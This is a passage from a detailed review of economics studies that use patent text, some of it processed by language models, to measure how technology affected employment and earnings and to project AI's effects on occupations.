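Inventions also increased employment in some industries. Where the number of relevant patents grew one standard deviation faster, employment across all occupations grew 8 to 11 points more over ten years. Liu and colleagues attribute this to new products and lower costs. Patterson pointed out that the measure combines patents with different effects on jobs. In telephones, long-distance repeaters and better cables expanded the market, while automatic exchanges replaced operators. All of these patents count toward the industry's patent growth, so the estimate for local operators includes some of the demand that the repeaters created.

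Employment fell more among older workers. In estimates that leave out the concentration score, one standard deviation more exposure lowered employment over ten years by about 2 points among workers who were 16 to 25 at the start and by about 11 points among those who were 46 to 65. Liu and colleagues suggest that older workers had more skills tied to the old methods. These figures measure the number of people in each occupation, while separate research follows the earnings of individual workers.

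### What technology favored in the 20th century

Liu and colleagues then calculated how much of the shift in American employment between 1910 and 2020 their estimates could explain. They compared groups of occupations by education, pay and the share of women workers. Middle-skill jobs here are production, transportation and construction work.

| Faster-growing group | Compared with | Actual gap in yearly growth, points | Gap attributed to technology, points | Share explained |
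|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most educated fifth of occupations | Least educated fifth | 3.1 | 1.1 | 35% |
| Low-skill services | Middle-skill jobs | 1.7 | 0.8 | 50% |
| Managers, professionals and technicians | Middle-skill jobs | 2.1 | 0.9 | 43% |
| Most female fifth of occupations | Least female fifth | 1.6 | 0.8 | 48% |

In each comparison, technology favored the group that grew. Machines replaced manual work on farms and in factories, where men with less education held most of the jobs, but replaced little office and service work. Liu and colleagues found that the decline of middle-skill jobs had probably started decades before 1980, although it was fastest after that year. Economists usually date its start to the computer era after 1980.

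Liu and colleagues' figures for the growth "predicted" by technology are fitted to past data. They estimated the effects of exposure separately for each starting decade, then used those same estimates to calculate the figures for the period. A real test would be to estimate the effects with data up to, say, 1980 and use them to predict growth over the next 40 years.

The explained shares also vary a lot between periods. Technology accounts for 31% of the shift toward female occupations from 1910 to 1960 and 145% from 1980 to 2020. The second figure means the calculated shift was larger than the actual one, so either some other force worked against it or the estimate is too high.

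### Whether the job descriptions contain hindsight

Because language models are trained on modern text, hindsight may bias the task lists they write for past occupations. The training text probably describes how automatic exchanges replaced telephone operators, so a model's task list for an operator in 1920 may dwell on plugging in cords and watching signal lights, the tasks that the patents address. Occupations that later collapsed would then score too high, and technology would appear more destructive than it was. If the model instead borrows from modern job descriptions, it may leave out tasks that machines have since taken over, and exposure would appear lower than it was.

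The sources the language model listed are worrying. For firemen in 1940, it listed a city report from that year, but also Wikipedia, a job advertisement site and a city's modern job description. For airplane mechanics in 1950, it listed the "Fourth Edition, Revised 1949" of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, although the fourth edition dates from 1977. Such a list does not show which sources the model actually used.

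Liu and colleagues checked the generated descriptions against the Dictionary for 1940 and 1980 and against O\*NET for 2010. In all three years, the generated tasks were much closer to the official description of the same occupation than to that of a randomly chosen one. This shows that the language model wrote about the right jobs. But it's a weak test of whether later knowledge affected the descriptions, because a description of a modern firefighter would also be closer to a 1939 description of a fireman than to one of a bookkeeper. The official descriptions may also have been among the pages the language model found. Liu and colleagues suspect this for 2010, where the match was especially close.

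Kerr (2025, *Technology and Labor Markets*) warned in his conference slides of "time leakage/circularity" and said he worried most about the data for the 1800s. His published comment suggests asking other language models, or human graders, whether a list of tasks fits an occupation in 1880 and which task looks most out of place. Another participant, Katharine Abraham, proposed telling the language model to ignore the official descriptions for recent decades, to see how well it does without them. Papanikolaou agreed that validation mattered, but replied that the language model did not always follow instructions and that it was hard to know which sources it consulted.

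Descriptions from two other language models without web search provide a partial test for hindsight. For 1850 to 1920, the three sets of descriptions gave quite different results. The ten-year effect of mean exposure ranged from a fall of about 9 points with the original descriptions to a small, statistically insignificant rise with Llama's. After 1910, all three sets showed declines, and from 1960 they agreed closely. This agreement does not rule out hindsight, since all three models were presumably trained on similar accounts of the past.

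Some evidence also suggests that hindsight is not the main explanation. Hindsight should distort the results most in the 19th century, when no official descriptions constrain the language model, yet the link between exposure and employment is weakest then, and it is close to zero between 1880 and 1920. Liu and colleagues suggest that inventions of that era may have complemented labor more, and that railways and immigration changed employment in other ways. They also note that census occupation codes were inconsistent before 1910. They base their main conclusions on the period after 1910, which deserves more trust, and the early data are too weak to support conclusions about the full two centuries in the title.

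### A model for projecting AI

To extend their analysis from history to AI, Liu and colleagues used a more detailed version of the task model, in which industries combine the work of many occupations and each task uses both labor and machines. When machines for a task get cheaper, they replace some of its labor, but they also make the occupation's output cheaper, which increases demand for that output.

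The outcome depends on two elasticities, which measure how readily firms switch when relative prices change. One, written ν, applies to switching between labor and machines within a task. The other, χ, applies to switching between occupations. If machines for all of an occupation's tasks become cheaper by the same small percentage, the direct effect on its wage is that percentage multiplied by:

−*s*(ν − χ) / (ζ + ν*s* + χ(1 − *s*))

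Here *s* is the share of costs that goes to machines, and ζ measures how readily workers move between occupations when pay changes. Multiplying the result by ζ gives the effect on employment. Both effects are negative when ν is greater than χ and zero when ν equals χ.

Liu and colleagues set *s* at 0.4, χ at 1.34 and ζ at 0.42, using earlier research. They set ν at 4.63, the value that reproduces the relative size of the effects of mean exposure and concentration in their own historical estimates. With these values the expression equals about −0.43. If machines for every task in an occupation became 10% cheaper, its wage would fall by about 4.3% and its employment by about 1.8%, before counting any growth in its industry. Employment falls less than pay because workers in the model are slow to leave an occupation.

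The AI scenario needs several more assumptions:

- AI can fully take on cognitive tasks that a person can learn in under a year. It can half take on those that need one to five years of preparation, and none that need more. About a third of all tasks are exposed under this rule.
- The price of AI falls by about 14% a year for ten years, as the price of computers did from 1984 to 2015. This adds up to a drop of roughly three quarters.
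- AI leads to new products, which increase demand for labor. Liu and colleagues estimated this effect from each industry's AI patents.

They ran one alternative scenario without the new products and another that replaced their own rule for exposed tasks with ratings from the OpenAI researchers' study that Webb had mentioned. The table shows the projected difference in labor demand between groups, in percent per year over the next decade.

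| Group compared | Baseline | No new products | OpenAI study's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most educated occupations, relative to least educated | −0.65 | −0.71 | −1.21 |
| Managers, relative to middle-skill jobs | −0.59 | −0.70 | −1.05 |
| Sales workers and professionals, relative to middle-skill jobs | −0.29 | −0.42 | −0.82 |
| Clerical workers and technicians, relative to middle-skill jobs | −0.85 | −0.95 | −1.12 |
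| Most female occupations, relative to least female | −0.53 | −0.57 | −0.56 |

In every scenario, AI partly reverses the pattern of the 20th century, and the effects are moderate. In the baseline, demand for clerical workers and technicians falls by about 8% over ten years relative to production, transportation and construction workers. The most educated occupations lose about 6% relative to the least educated, although occupations with average levels of education shrink the most.

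Like Webb's estimates, these figures are all relative, so they don't measure changes in the total number of jobs. At the conference, two economists suggested estimating the total by adding assumptions about how many people would want to work at a given wage. Papanikolaou replied that the team would have little evidence for choosing those assumptions.

Patents play a small part in the AI projections. Liu and colleagues assumed that AI does cognitive work that needs limited experience, whereas Webb matched AI patents to tasks to decide which jobs are exposed. Patents affect the projections only through the value of ν and the new products, and removing the new products changes the results little. On their conference slides, Liu and colleagues introduced the AI projection with the word "Speculation".

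### Whether the past carries over to AI

The study's results are a reason for caution when projecting from one wave of technology to the next. Between 1910 and 1970, exposure of cognitive tasks went along with faster employment growth, probably because machines such as calculators made office workers more productive. Between 1960 and 2020, it went along with slower employment growth, as computers and software began to take over some of that work. A 1960 forecast based on the earlier estimates would have had the wrong sign for cognitive tasks in the computer era. Only exposure of manual tasks had a consistently negative effect, and exposure of interpersonal tasks had no clear effect in any period.

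The AI projection nevertheless uses a single value of ν for all tasks, taken from estimates that pool a century in which most exposure was in manual tasks. Liu and colleagues assume that AI substitutes for cognitive tasks. The direction of the result largely follows from that assumption, since better-paid and office jobs contain more cognitive tasks. The historical estimates mainly affect the size of the effect. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that AI could instead make workers more capable, and that their model leaves out any new tasks AI creates.

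Patterson's main criticism also applies to the value of ν. She noted that the language model returns 10 to 15 tasks for almost any occupation, from tollbooth operator to dentist. A telephone operator's one core duty, connecting calls, is split into several entries, each weighted the same as a minor duty. Losing that core duty therefore looks like exposure spread across many tasks, while exposure of only minor duties looks concentrated.

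Under this reading, occupations with concentrated exposure may have done better because machines did not take over their core work, not because workers moved to other tasks. If workers can switch to other tasks, an occupation could survive AI automating a core task, but if Patterson's alternative is right, it might not. She suggested using the language model to estimate how much of a job each task represents. When she tried this for operators, its estimate was that connecting and monitoring calls made up about 80% of the work.

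Lawrence Schmidt, one of the study's authors, replied that splitting up a core task works as a rough weighting, since important tasks appear more often in the list. Papanikolaou added that the team had found similar results in related research using O\*NET's importance ratings. Both said that language models were not yet good at producing numerical weights. These replies make the average scores more credible but do not establish why concentration helped. Because ν comes from the relative size of the two effects, a different explanation of concentration would also undermine the value used for AI.

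Michèle Tertilt raised a similar objection to the projected decline in female occupations, which surprised her because many women work as teachers, nurses and childcare workers, jobs that seem hard to automate. She wondered whether giving every task equal weight had exaggerated the importance of the few tasks AI could do. Papanikolaou explained that the result comes from the large number of women in clerical and administrative work, most of which the team expects AI to be able to do.

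Kerr raised the broader problem that an invention can change employment without resembling the tasks of the people affected, as with mobile banking and bank tellers. The biggest threat to coal miners may come from solar panels and batteries. In the mid-2000s, a forecaster might have guessed that smartphones would handle payments and navigation, but few would have foreseen that their largest effect on work so far would be ride-sharing. Kerr also doubted that AI would stay limited to cognitive work. If companies combine it with robots and self-driving vehicles, he wrote, "all bets are off" about which occupations are most threatened. The manual jobs that gain in Liu and colleagues' scenarios would then be exposed too, and the projected reversal might not happen.

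The speed of the change is just as uncertain. John Haltiwanger pointed out that the barcode, patented in 1952, took decades to transform retail work. Abraham noted that factories were also slow to electrify, partly because it required large investments, and that faster adoption of AI could disrupt workers more. In the model, AI gets cheaper at a rate that Liu and colleagues set, and firms respond immediately.

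## Telling patents that replace workers from patents that assist them

Liu and colleagues' scores do not separate inventions that replace workers from those that assist them. Two other studies divide exposure into labor-saving and labor-augmenting parts. Labor-saving technology does tasks that workers used to do, while labor-augmenting technology makes workers more productive at tasks they keep.

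One study separates patents that replace workers from patents that assist them by the kind of task each patent resembles. The other compares patents with what an occupation produces as well as with what its workers do. Bryan Seegmiller, an economist at Northwestern University, worked on both studies, and both match texts in much the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

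### Routine and non-routine tasks

*Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2021) started with a single exposure score. Workers whose score was one standard deviation higher earned about 2% less over the next five years, and the best-paid workers in each job lost more than 4%. Automation could explain losses among low-paid workers, but it did not easily explain why the best-paid did worst. Kogan and colleagues suspected that the score counted both machines that replaced people and new tools that existing workers did not know how to use.

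In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) divided each occupation's tasks into routine ones, which follow explicit rules, and non-routine ones, which need judgment. They assumed that patents resembling routine tasks replace workers and that patents resembling non-routine tasks assist them, following Autor, Levy and Murnane's 2003 argument about computers.

GPT-4 classified about 90,000 sentences from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, labeling 62% routine, 15% non-routine and 22% a mixture. The mixtures were counted as non-routine. Across occupations, the share of routine tasks had a correlation of 0.81 with an older index that economists had built from O\*NET ratings.

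On the patent side, they kept only breakthroughs, the most important tenth of patents by the text comparison that Liu and colleagues also used. They compared breakthroughs with tasks using an older kind of embedding, which has 300 numbers for each word. A document's embedding is the average over its nouns and verbs, with more weight on words that are frequent in that document and rare in others. They set the lowest 80% of similarity scores to zero and rescaled the rest to run from 0 to 1. A worker's exposure is then:

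Labor-saving exposure = *θ* × ln(1 + Σ*ρ*)

*θ* is the share of the occupation's tasks that are routine, and *ρ* is the score between those tasks and one breakthrough patent. The sum covers all the breakthrough patents that firms in the worker's industry received that year. Labor-augmenting exposure has the same form but uses the non-routine share and the scores for non-routine tasks.

The label applies to a patent and an occupation together, so one patent can be both labor-augmenting and labor-saving. A 1980s patent on a process for copying DNA sequences is labor-augmenting for biochemists, because it resembles their non-routine tasks, and labor-saving for laboratory technicians, because it resembles their routine ones. An automated loan processing system resembles both the routine and non-routine tasks of loan officers. Other matches are harder to defend, such as a method of building a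 behavioral profile of a computer user, which is labeled labor-saving for order clerks.

A bigger weakness is that a patent counts only in the industry of the firm that owns it. If a software company patents a program for architects, the measure assigns the exposure to the software company's staff. To test whether this affected their results, Kogan and colleagues also assigned patents to the industries that buy from the patenting industry. Most results hardly changed, but the average effect of labor-augmenting technology on existing workers' earnings was no longer statistically significant. This matters for AI because technology companies own many of the patents, while their customers' employees do much of the affected work.

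### Earnings, job loss and employment

Census data give the average pay in an occupation, which can change because different people work in it. Kogan and colleagues instead linked Social Security earnings records to a household survey that recorded people's occupations, so they could follow the same person through changes of employer, industry or occupation. The data contain about 2.8 million yearly observations of workers aged 25 to 55, from 1981 to 2016. They compared workers of the same age and with similar past earnings whose jobs differed in exposure.

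The table shows the effect of moving from median exposure to the 90th percentile. The first two rows cover everyone in an occupation within one industry, and the other rows cover individuals.

| Outcome | Labor-saving | Labor-augmenting |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, after 10 years | −3.9% | +8.3% |
| Total pay, after 10 years | −4.6% | +9.1% |
| Earnings of existing workers over 5 years | −2.1% | −1.3% |
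| Earnings of newcomers over 5 years, relative to similar existing workers | No clear effect | +4.1% |
| Chance of job loss within 5 years | +1.1 points | +0.7 points |

Employment fell where patents matched routine tasks and rose where they matched non-routine ones, which supports the labels. But existing workers lost earnings in both cases. For scale, average five-year earnings growth fell by 5.2 points from peak to trough in the Great Recession.

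The records do not show who was laid off, so Kogan and colleagues counted a job loss when someone changed employer within five years and was also among the fifth of workers with the worst earnings growth. About 17% of workers met this definition regardless of the technology, and their earnings fell by roughly 60% on average. The extra job losses linked to labor-saving technology account for about half of its average effect, so the 2.1% consists largely of big losses for a few people.

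The two kinds of technology hurt different workers. The next table shows how existing workers' earnings changed over five years, with pay ranked against others in the same occupation and industry.

| Group | Labor-saving | Labor-augmenting |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 to 35 | −2.2% | 0.0% |
| Aged 35 to 45 | −1.5% | −1.7% |
| Aged 45 to 55 | −2.8% | −1.8% |
| Lowest-paid quarter | −2.1% | −0.9% |
| 75th to 95th percentile of pay | −2.3% | −2.0% |
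| Highest-paid 5% | −2.6% | −4.6% |

Labor-saving technology lowered earnings by similar amounts for workers of all ages and pay levels, and it affected office workers as well as factory workers. Labor-augmenting technology did little measurable harm to young workers or those in the lower half of the pay range, but it raised the chance of job loss by 3.8 percentage points among the highest-paid 5%.

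These are direct effects on the people whose tasks the patents resemble. Innovation also helped others in the same industry. A one standard deviation rise in an industry's overall exposure was associated with about 2.5% higher earnings for all its workers over five years. This comparison is less exact because it is between different industries.

Firms might also have aimed their inventions at jobs that were already in decline. Kogan and colleagues found that workers' past wage growth did not predict their later exposure. They also used an instrument like the one in Liu and colleagues' study, which predicts exposure from earlier breakthroughs in other fields. In those estimates, existing workers' earnings fell 2.3% from labor-saving technology and 1.2% from labor-augmenting technology, but the second figure was no longer statistically significant, and neither was the fall in employment from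 labor-saving technology. The evidence is firmest for the earnings losses from labor-saving technology and the job growth from labor-augmenting technology.

### What changed between 2023 and 2025

Kogan and colleagues had circulated a version of the paper in October 2023, and they revised it in November 2025. The main pattern held.

| Result | 2023 version | 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Existing workers' earnings, labor-saving | −2.5% | −2.1% |
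| Existing workers' earnings, labor-augmenting | −1.3% | −1.3% |
| Highest-paid 5%, labor-augmenting | −4.2% | −4.6% |
| Employment, labor-saving | −4.4% | −3.9% |
| Employment, labor-augmenting | +9.1% | +8.3% |
| Average pay in the occupation, labor-saving | About zero | −0.7% |

The revision includes the estimates with the instrument and a direct comparison of newcomers with existing workers. In 2023, Kogan and colleagues had inferred that newcomers benefited, since average pay in the occupation rose slightly while existing workers' earnings fell. The comparison supports that inference only modestly. It uses about 57,500 observations, and people who choose to enter a changing occupation may differ from those already in it in ways the data do not record. The revision's main text also omits a forecast of AI's effects that closed the 2023 version.

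### Why an occupation can grow while its workers lose

Suppose a new design tool arrives in an occupation with 100 workers who each earn $60,000. Ninety stay and earn $59,400, because they are slower with the new tool than with the old one. The other ten leave for jobs that pay $57,000 on average. The tool makes the occupation's work cheaper or better, so demand for that work rises, and firms hire 18 newcomers who trained on the tool and earn $63,000.

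The occupation now has 108 workers, 8% more than before. The original 100 earn $59,160 on average, 1.4% less than before, but the average across all 108 is still $60,000. Anyone comparing one census with the next would therefore conclude that the tool created jobs and left pay unchanged, and would miss the fall in the original workers' pay.

Kogan and colleagues explain their results by arguing that part of a worker's skill is specific to one generation of technology and loses value when the next one arrives. The people who know the old technology best have the most to lose, which fits the large losses among older and highly paid workers. If high pay reflected bargaining power instead of skill, firms would have a reason to aim labor-saving technology at their most expensive staff, but this technology did not hit the highest-paid workers much harder than others.

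The same distinction appears in their version of the task model. Labor loses in a task when ν, the ease of switching between workers and machines that Liu and colleagues also used, is greater than ψ, the ease of switching between tasks. Kogan and colleagues estimated ψ at 1.21, and ν at 1.70 for routine tasks and 0.86 for non-routine ones. They chose these values to fit their own results, so they are not separate evidence. But they do cast doubt on Liu and colleagues' use of a single ν of 4.63 for every task when projecting AI's effects.

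### Matching patents to what an occupation produces

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) uses the Census Bureau's index of job titles as evidence of new work, which O\*NET misses. People answering the census describe their jobs in their own words, and clerks use the index to sort the answers into occupations. When clerks repeatedly find a title that does not fit, managers decide whether to add it. Each decade's index has about 35,000 titles.

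Autor and colleagues compared successive editions from 1930 to 2018 and discarded titles that only reworded existing ones. "Airplane designer" entered in 1950, "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000, and "Sommelier" in 2010. The Bureau adds a title only once it is common enough, so people had usually been doing the work for some time before the title appeared.

Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60% of workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles had entered the index since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production work. These figures are rough because the Bureau does not count the people under each title. They assumed that if a third of an occupation's titles are new, a third of its workers hold them. When they checked this against the full 1940 census, the number of workers in new titles rose with the share of new titles, but less than one for one.

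They used the same job titles to identify labor-augmenting patents, which they call augmentation innovations. An occupation's job titles describe its outputs, or what it offers, while the Dictionary of Occupational Titles describes its inputs, or what its workers do. A patent counts as augmentation if its text is similar to the job titles and as automation if its text is similar to the task descriptions, so it can be both or neither. For both comparisons, they used all US utility patents (the ordinary kind, for inventions) from 1920 to 2018, kept the 15% most similar patent-occupation pairs, and gave more weight to patents with more citations than others of the same age.

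A patent on strengthening and repairing fingernails, for example, counts as augmentation for personal appearance workers, whose job titles include "Technician, fingernail". An automatic mail processing machine counts as automation for mail handlers. A wash-and-wear coat also counts as automation for laundry and dry-cleaning workers, although it does none of their tasks. It makes the tasks unnecessary, which also harms the workers, so matching words can be useful even when "automation" is the wrong description.

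Occupations with many automation patents also tend to have many augmentation patents, which makes their effects hard to separate. But augmentation patents strongly predicted which occupations would gain new job titles, while automation patents did not. Employment and total pay rose in occupations exposed to augmentation and fell in those exposed to automation. Autor and colleagues found the same pattern when they used breakthroughs from two decades earlier as an instrumental variable.

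Patents do not account for all new work. Competition from Chinese imports slowed the appearance of new job titles in the occupations it hit, and changes in the population's age structure created new titles in others. These demographic changes help explain the growth of new low-paid personal services. Few augmentation patents relate to this work, so a forecast from patents alone would miss much of it.

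### Architects under both methods

The two studies can interpret the same patent in opposite ways. In Kogan and colleagues' data, the patent closest to architects' non-routine tasks covers a system for estimating construction costs, so it counts as labor-augmenting.

Suppose 30% of architects' tasks are routine, and in one year architecture firms receive breakthrough patents whose scores add up to 1 for the routine tasks and 3 for the others. Labor-saving exposure is 0.3 × ln 2, or 0.21, and labor-augmenting exposure is 0.7 × ln 4, or 0.97. Architects are then mainly exposed to technology that should increase their numbers. If they moved from the median to the 90th percentile of labor-augmenting exposure, the historical estimates imply 8.3% more jobs after ten years. Architects already working would earn 1.3% less over five years, and the highest-paid 5% of them would earn 4.6% less.

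Autor and colleagues would compare the same patent with the architects' whole task description, routine or not. The patent resembles something architects do, so it would probably count as automation. It would count as augmentation only if it also resembled the job titles listed under architects, which are names for kinds of architect and have little to do with costing a building. A patent on a new kind of building would be more likely to match those titles.

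The patent assists architects if clients hire them for designs, because faster cost estimates free up time for designing, but it replaces them if clients pay mainly for estimates. Task sentences and job titles don't show what clients pay for, and both studies rely on the errors averaging out over thousands of patents.

### Whether anyone could make the split in advance

Kogan and colleagues had GPT-4 identify routine tasks using a rule that economists had worked out from the experience of computers. The rule defines routine tasks partly as ones that programmed instructions can specify and machines can perform. Kogan and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's answers may reflect the current state of technology. If so, a task that software took over in the 1990s may be labeled "routine" partly because software took it over. The labels' strong correlation with the older index is some reassurance,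 but economists also built that index after the fact.

Another obstacle is that identifying a breakthrough takes five years of later patents, and the median breakthrough patent took three years from application to grant. A patent filed at the end of 2022 would typically have been granted around the end of 2025, and this test could not identify it as a breakthrough before about 2030. The citation weights in *New Frontiers* also depend on later patents.

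Autor and colleagues come closer to a fair test in one respect. They used task descriptions from 1939 for employment from 1940 to 1980, and from 1977 for the period after 1980, so later changes in the jobs could not affect the text. But their patents come from the same decades as the employment changes they are used to explain. Some job titles would also have appeared too late for a forecaster to use. "Technician, fingernail" first appeared in the 2000 edition of the index, after the fingernail patent of 1999. Estimates from the first period would also have been too optimistic for the second, because automation reduced labor demand more after 1980 than before, while augmentation did not raise it more. Autor and colleagues caution that their measures are too imprecise to settle the size of this change.

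Kogan and colleagues' instrument is the closest thing to a forecast in either study. It uses breakthroughs from 5 to 20 years earlier, and the tasks that each field's breakthroughs resembled 5 to 10 years earlier. A forecaster could have assembled most of this information at the time, and the instrument predicted actual exposure well. But it works only if a field's new inventions affect the same tasks as its older ones, which stopped being true of AI when it moved from images and measurements to text.

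The rule about routine tasks also fails for AI. Drafting a report or writing a program takes judgment, so patents on language models would count as labor-augmenting for writers and programmers even if the models did the whole task. In their 2023 forecast of AI's effects, Kogan and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether AI could do each task with little human help, and whether this was feasible now or soon, instead of using the rule or the patents. They counted tasks that AI could do alone as replaced and the others as assisted.

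Kogan and colleagues predicted that office and administrative workers would lose about 8.7% of their earnings relative to other workers over the next five years. Automation of their tasks took away 6.9%, higher productivity in their other tasks added 6.8%, and outdated skills took away 8.6%. Nearly all of the net loss therefore comes from outdated skills, and they noted that this effect could be much smaller for AI, because workers have no earlier generation of AI skills to lose. They set the overall scale of these estimates by assuming that the worst-hit occupation would lose 10%, a figure based on order clerks after the arrival of online shopping.

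The researchers had more confidence in the ranking of occupations, which rests on GPT-4's answers. Bank tellers, typists and data entry clerks ranked as the most exposed to automation, while insurance underwriters, medical transcriptionists and customer service representatives ranked as the most exposed to AI as an aid. Medical transcriptionists are a surprising entry on the second list, since their main task is turning recorded speech into text, which software can do.

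## Counting automation patents by industry, place and firm

Researchers can also work without job descriptions. They classify each patent as automation or not, identify the industries that would use it, and compare places or firms that differ in how many automation patents affect them. This avoids the problem of O\*NET's wording. It also changes what the results measure, because the number of jobs in a town reflects both the tasks machines take over and the hiring that follows when production gets cheaper.

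### Sorting five million patents

Mann and Püttmann (2023), in *Benign Effects of Automation*, classified 5 million US patents from 1976 to 2014 as automation patents or not. They defined an automation patent as one for a machine or program that carries out a process on its own, with people needed only to start and supervise it. The definition covers assembly robots, self-checkout kiosks and gaming machines, whether or not anyone loses work.

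Mann and Püttmann labeled 560 randomly drawn patents by hand, and a second person reviewed every label. They then trained a Naive Bayes classifier on these examples. For each of 623 word stems, such as "automat", "output" and "detect", the classifier estimates how often the stem appears in automation patents and how often in others. It combines these frequencies for a new patent, treating each stem as independent evidence, and picks the more likely label. They classified most chemical and drug patents as non-automation by default, because those patents use words like "automatic" in a different sense.

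On 199 other hand-labeled patents, the classifier agreed with the human label 77% of the time. It wrongly flagged 23% of the non-automation patents and missed 22% of the automation patents. Only about a quarter of the training patents were automation patents. In a batch of 100 patents with that mix, the classifier would correctly flag about 20 of the 25 automation patents and wrongly flag about 17 of the other 75, so nearly half of the flagged patents would not be automation patents.

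Mann and Püttmann argue that such errors only add noise, which makes a real effect harder to detect. That is true if the errors are unrelated to industry and period, which is hard to be sure of. By their count, automation grew from 23% of patents in 1976 to 59% in 2014. An earlier draft (Mann and Püttmann, 2017) put the rise at 25% to 67%. Both versions show an upward trend, but its size evidently depends on details of the method.

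### From patents to industries and towns

Kogan and colleagues mostly counted a patent in the industry of the firm that owned it. Mann and Püttmann instead counted patents in the industries likely to use them, based on Canadian data. Canadian patent officers recorded the likely industry of use for each patent granted between 1978 and 1993, and an earlier researcher had used 148,000 of these records to calculate how often patents with a given technology code went to each industry. Mann and Püttmann applied these frequencies to US patents. If patents with a certain code went equally often to two industries, a US patent with that code counted as half a patent in each.

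The Canadian records Mann and Püttmann used to match patents to industries date from 1990 to 1993, so the match gets less reliable for later inventions. It also assigns 79% of automation patents to manufacturing and few to finance or retail. Computer making has by far the most, and that category includes the manufacture of cash machines, so some patents on cash machines may count toward the factories that build them instead of the banks that use them. Mann and Püttmann ran placebo tests on this problem and concluded that it did not account for their results.

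To measure local exposure, they used commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most people both live and work. There are 722 on the US mainland. A zone's exposure over five years is:

Exposure = Σ (*share of local jobs in the industry* × Σ ln(1 + *automation patents that year*))

The inner sum runs over the five years and the outer sum over industries. Suppose machinery makers receive 99 automation patents a year and hotels receive none. The inner sum is then 5 × ln 100, or about 23, for machinery and 0 for hotels. A town with 30% of its jobs in machinery and the rest in hotels has an exposure of about 6.9, and a town with 10% in machinery has about 2.3.

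### Employment rose, but not in factories

Mann and Püttmann compared changes in the share of adults with a job over seven five-year periods from 1977 to 2011. The table shows the effect of one extra unit of exposure on that share, in percentage points. In any given year, a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure was 1.2 to 2.0 units above one at the 25th.

| Jobs counted | Simple estimate | Estimate with instruments |
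|---|---|---|
| All | +0.44 | +0.36 |
| Manufacturing | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Everything else, mainly services | +0.40 | +0.35 |

An effect of 0.36 points is about a quarter of the average zone's rise in employment share, which was 1.42 points per period. All of the gain came from outside manufacturing. Business services and mining gained most, while makers of machinery, computers and transportation equipment lost jobs. The method assigns most automation patents to factories, so the results are mainly evidence about what happens to service jobs in places where factories automate. They are much weaker evidence about the automation of services.

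The effects also varied by place and period. In zones with many routine factory jobs, automation reduced manufacturing employment and created fewer service jobs. On average it had no clear effect on wages, but it raised them by about 5% per unit in a zone without routine jobs and lowered them where routine service work was common. The overall employment gains were statistically significant only until the mid-1990s. In the 2000s, automation was linked to clear losses in manufacturing, so a forecast based on the earlier decades would have been too optimistic.

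These estimates are not forecasts, because the patents and the employment changes come from the same five years. Oddly, non-automation patents lowered employment by 0.28 points per unit, nearly as much as automation patents raised it. Mann and Püttmann speculate that this may be because many drug and chemical patents exist to block competitors. They report that the result for automation holds when they leave the other patents out.

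### Why the unit of analysis matters

Webb found that occupations exposed to robots and software declined relative to others in the same industry, while Mann and Püttmann found that places exposed to automation gained jobs. Both can be right. In a town with 10,000 jobs, for example, a factory with 1,000 assemblers might replace 100 of them with machines. Its lower costs could let it sell more and buy more from local trucking, repair and software firms, which together hire 150 people.

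A study of occupations would report that assembly work shrank by 10%, while a study of the town would report that employment grew by 0.5%. A study that followed the 100 assemblers might find that many had taken worse-paid work, even if some filled the new jobs. "Automation destroyed jobs" and "automation created jobs" are both accurate descriptions of this town, so a forecast needs to specify whose employment it predicts.

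Town-level estimates compare places with each other, so they can miss effects that spread from one place to another. If a factory that automates takes sales from a competitor in another state, the job losses there do not appear in its own town's figures, and the national effect could be smaller than the local one or even negative. Mann and Püttmann's results are good evidence that local service jobs can make up for factory losses, but they do not show how automation changed the total number of jobs nationally.

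### Automation in machinery

Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *Induced Automation Innovation*, used a stricter definition. They looked for inventions that let equipment replace workers in existing tasks, and only in machinery, which accounts for about 18% of patents. They classified each patent by its technology codes rather than its own wording. Inventors describe similar machines in different words, so the combined text of hundreds of patents with the same code is much stronger evidence than the text of one patent.

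They searched about 268,000 European machinery applications for keywords such as "robot", "numerical control" and "labor", and calculated the share of patents under each technology code that contained at least one. The share was 91% for manipulators mounted on wheels and 13% for portable hoists. A code counted as automation if its share exceeded 48%, the level that separates the top 5% of the main machinery codes. Any patent in the world with such a code also counted, regardless of its text. This method correctly includes, for example, an automated storage cabinet whose patent contains none of the keywords, but it mislabels patents that are exceptions within their code.

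When Hémous and colleagues compared the two methods on 738,000 US machinery patents, theirs labeled 9.4% as automation and Mann and Püttmann's labeled 29.8%. Mann and Püttmann's method also labeled about 70% of the patents that Hémous and colleagues' method did. The biggest disagreements involved printers and elevators. Mann and Püttmann's classifier flagged 97% of patents on elevator control systems, while the codes used by Hémous and colleagues flagged 1%. Elevators run automatically but no longer replace workers. Two counts of "automation patents" can therefore differ threefold without either being wrong, which makes it risky to compare results across studies.

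By the stricter measure, US industries where automation made up a larger share of machinery patents lost more routine work between 1980 and 1998. Within manufacturing, these industries also saw a larger fall in the share of income going to labor. Hémous and colleagues also found lower employment within manufacturing but no clear effect across the whole economy, which fits the contrast between factories and towns.

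### Wages steer invention

High wages can also lead to more automation patents, because companies that make machines have more reason to develop labor-saving ones when their customers' workers are expensive. A correlation between patents and later job losses may therefore partly reflect the high wages that prompted both. Hémous and colleagues measured how strongly automation patenting responds to wages.

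Hémous and colleagues used data on 3,236 firms that filed for more than half of the world's automation patents in machinery between 1997 and 2011, counting only inventions with applications in at least two countries. The data do not show who bought each firm's machines, so the team inferred its markets from the countries where it had sought patents before 1995, since firms rarely pay for protection where they do not expect to sell. They averaged low-skill labor costs across those countries, giving more weight to a firm's main markets.

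Suppose a firm's weights are 0.6 for Germany and 0.4 for the United States, where wages start out equal. If low-skill labor costs rise by 5% in Germany only, the average low-skill labor cost faced by the firm's customers rises by 3%. The study's estimates imply that each 1% increase leads to 2% to 5% more automation patents two years later, so this firm would file 6% to 15% more.

Several checks support a causal reading:

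- The same firms' other machinery patents hardly responded to wages, so the result does not come from a general rise in invention.
- Higher wages for college-educated workers, who often run and maintain the machines, reduced automation patenting.
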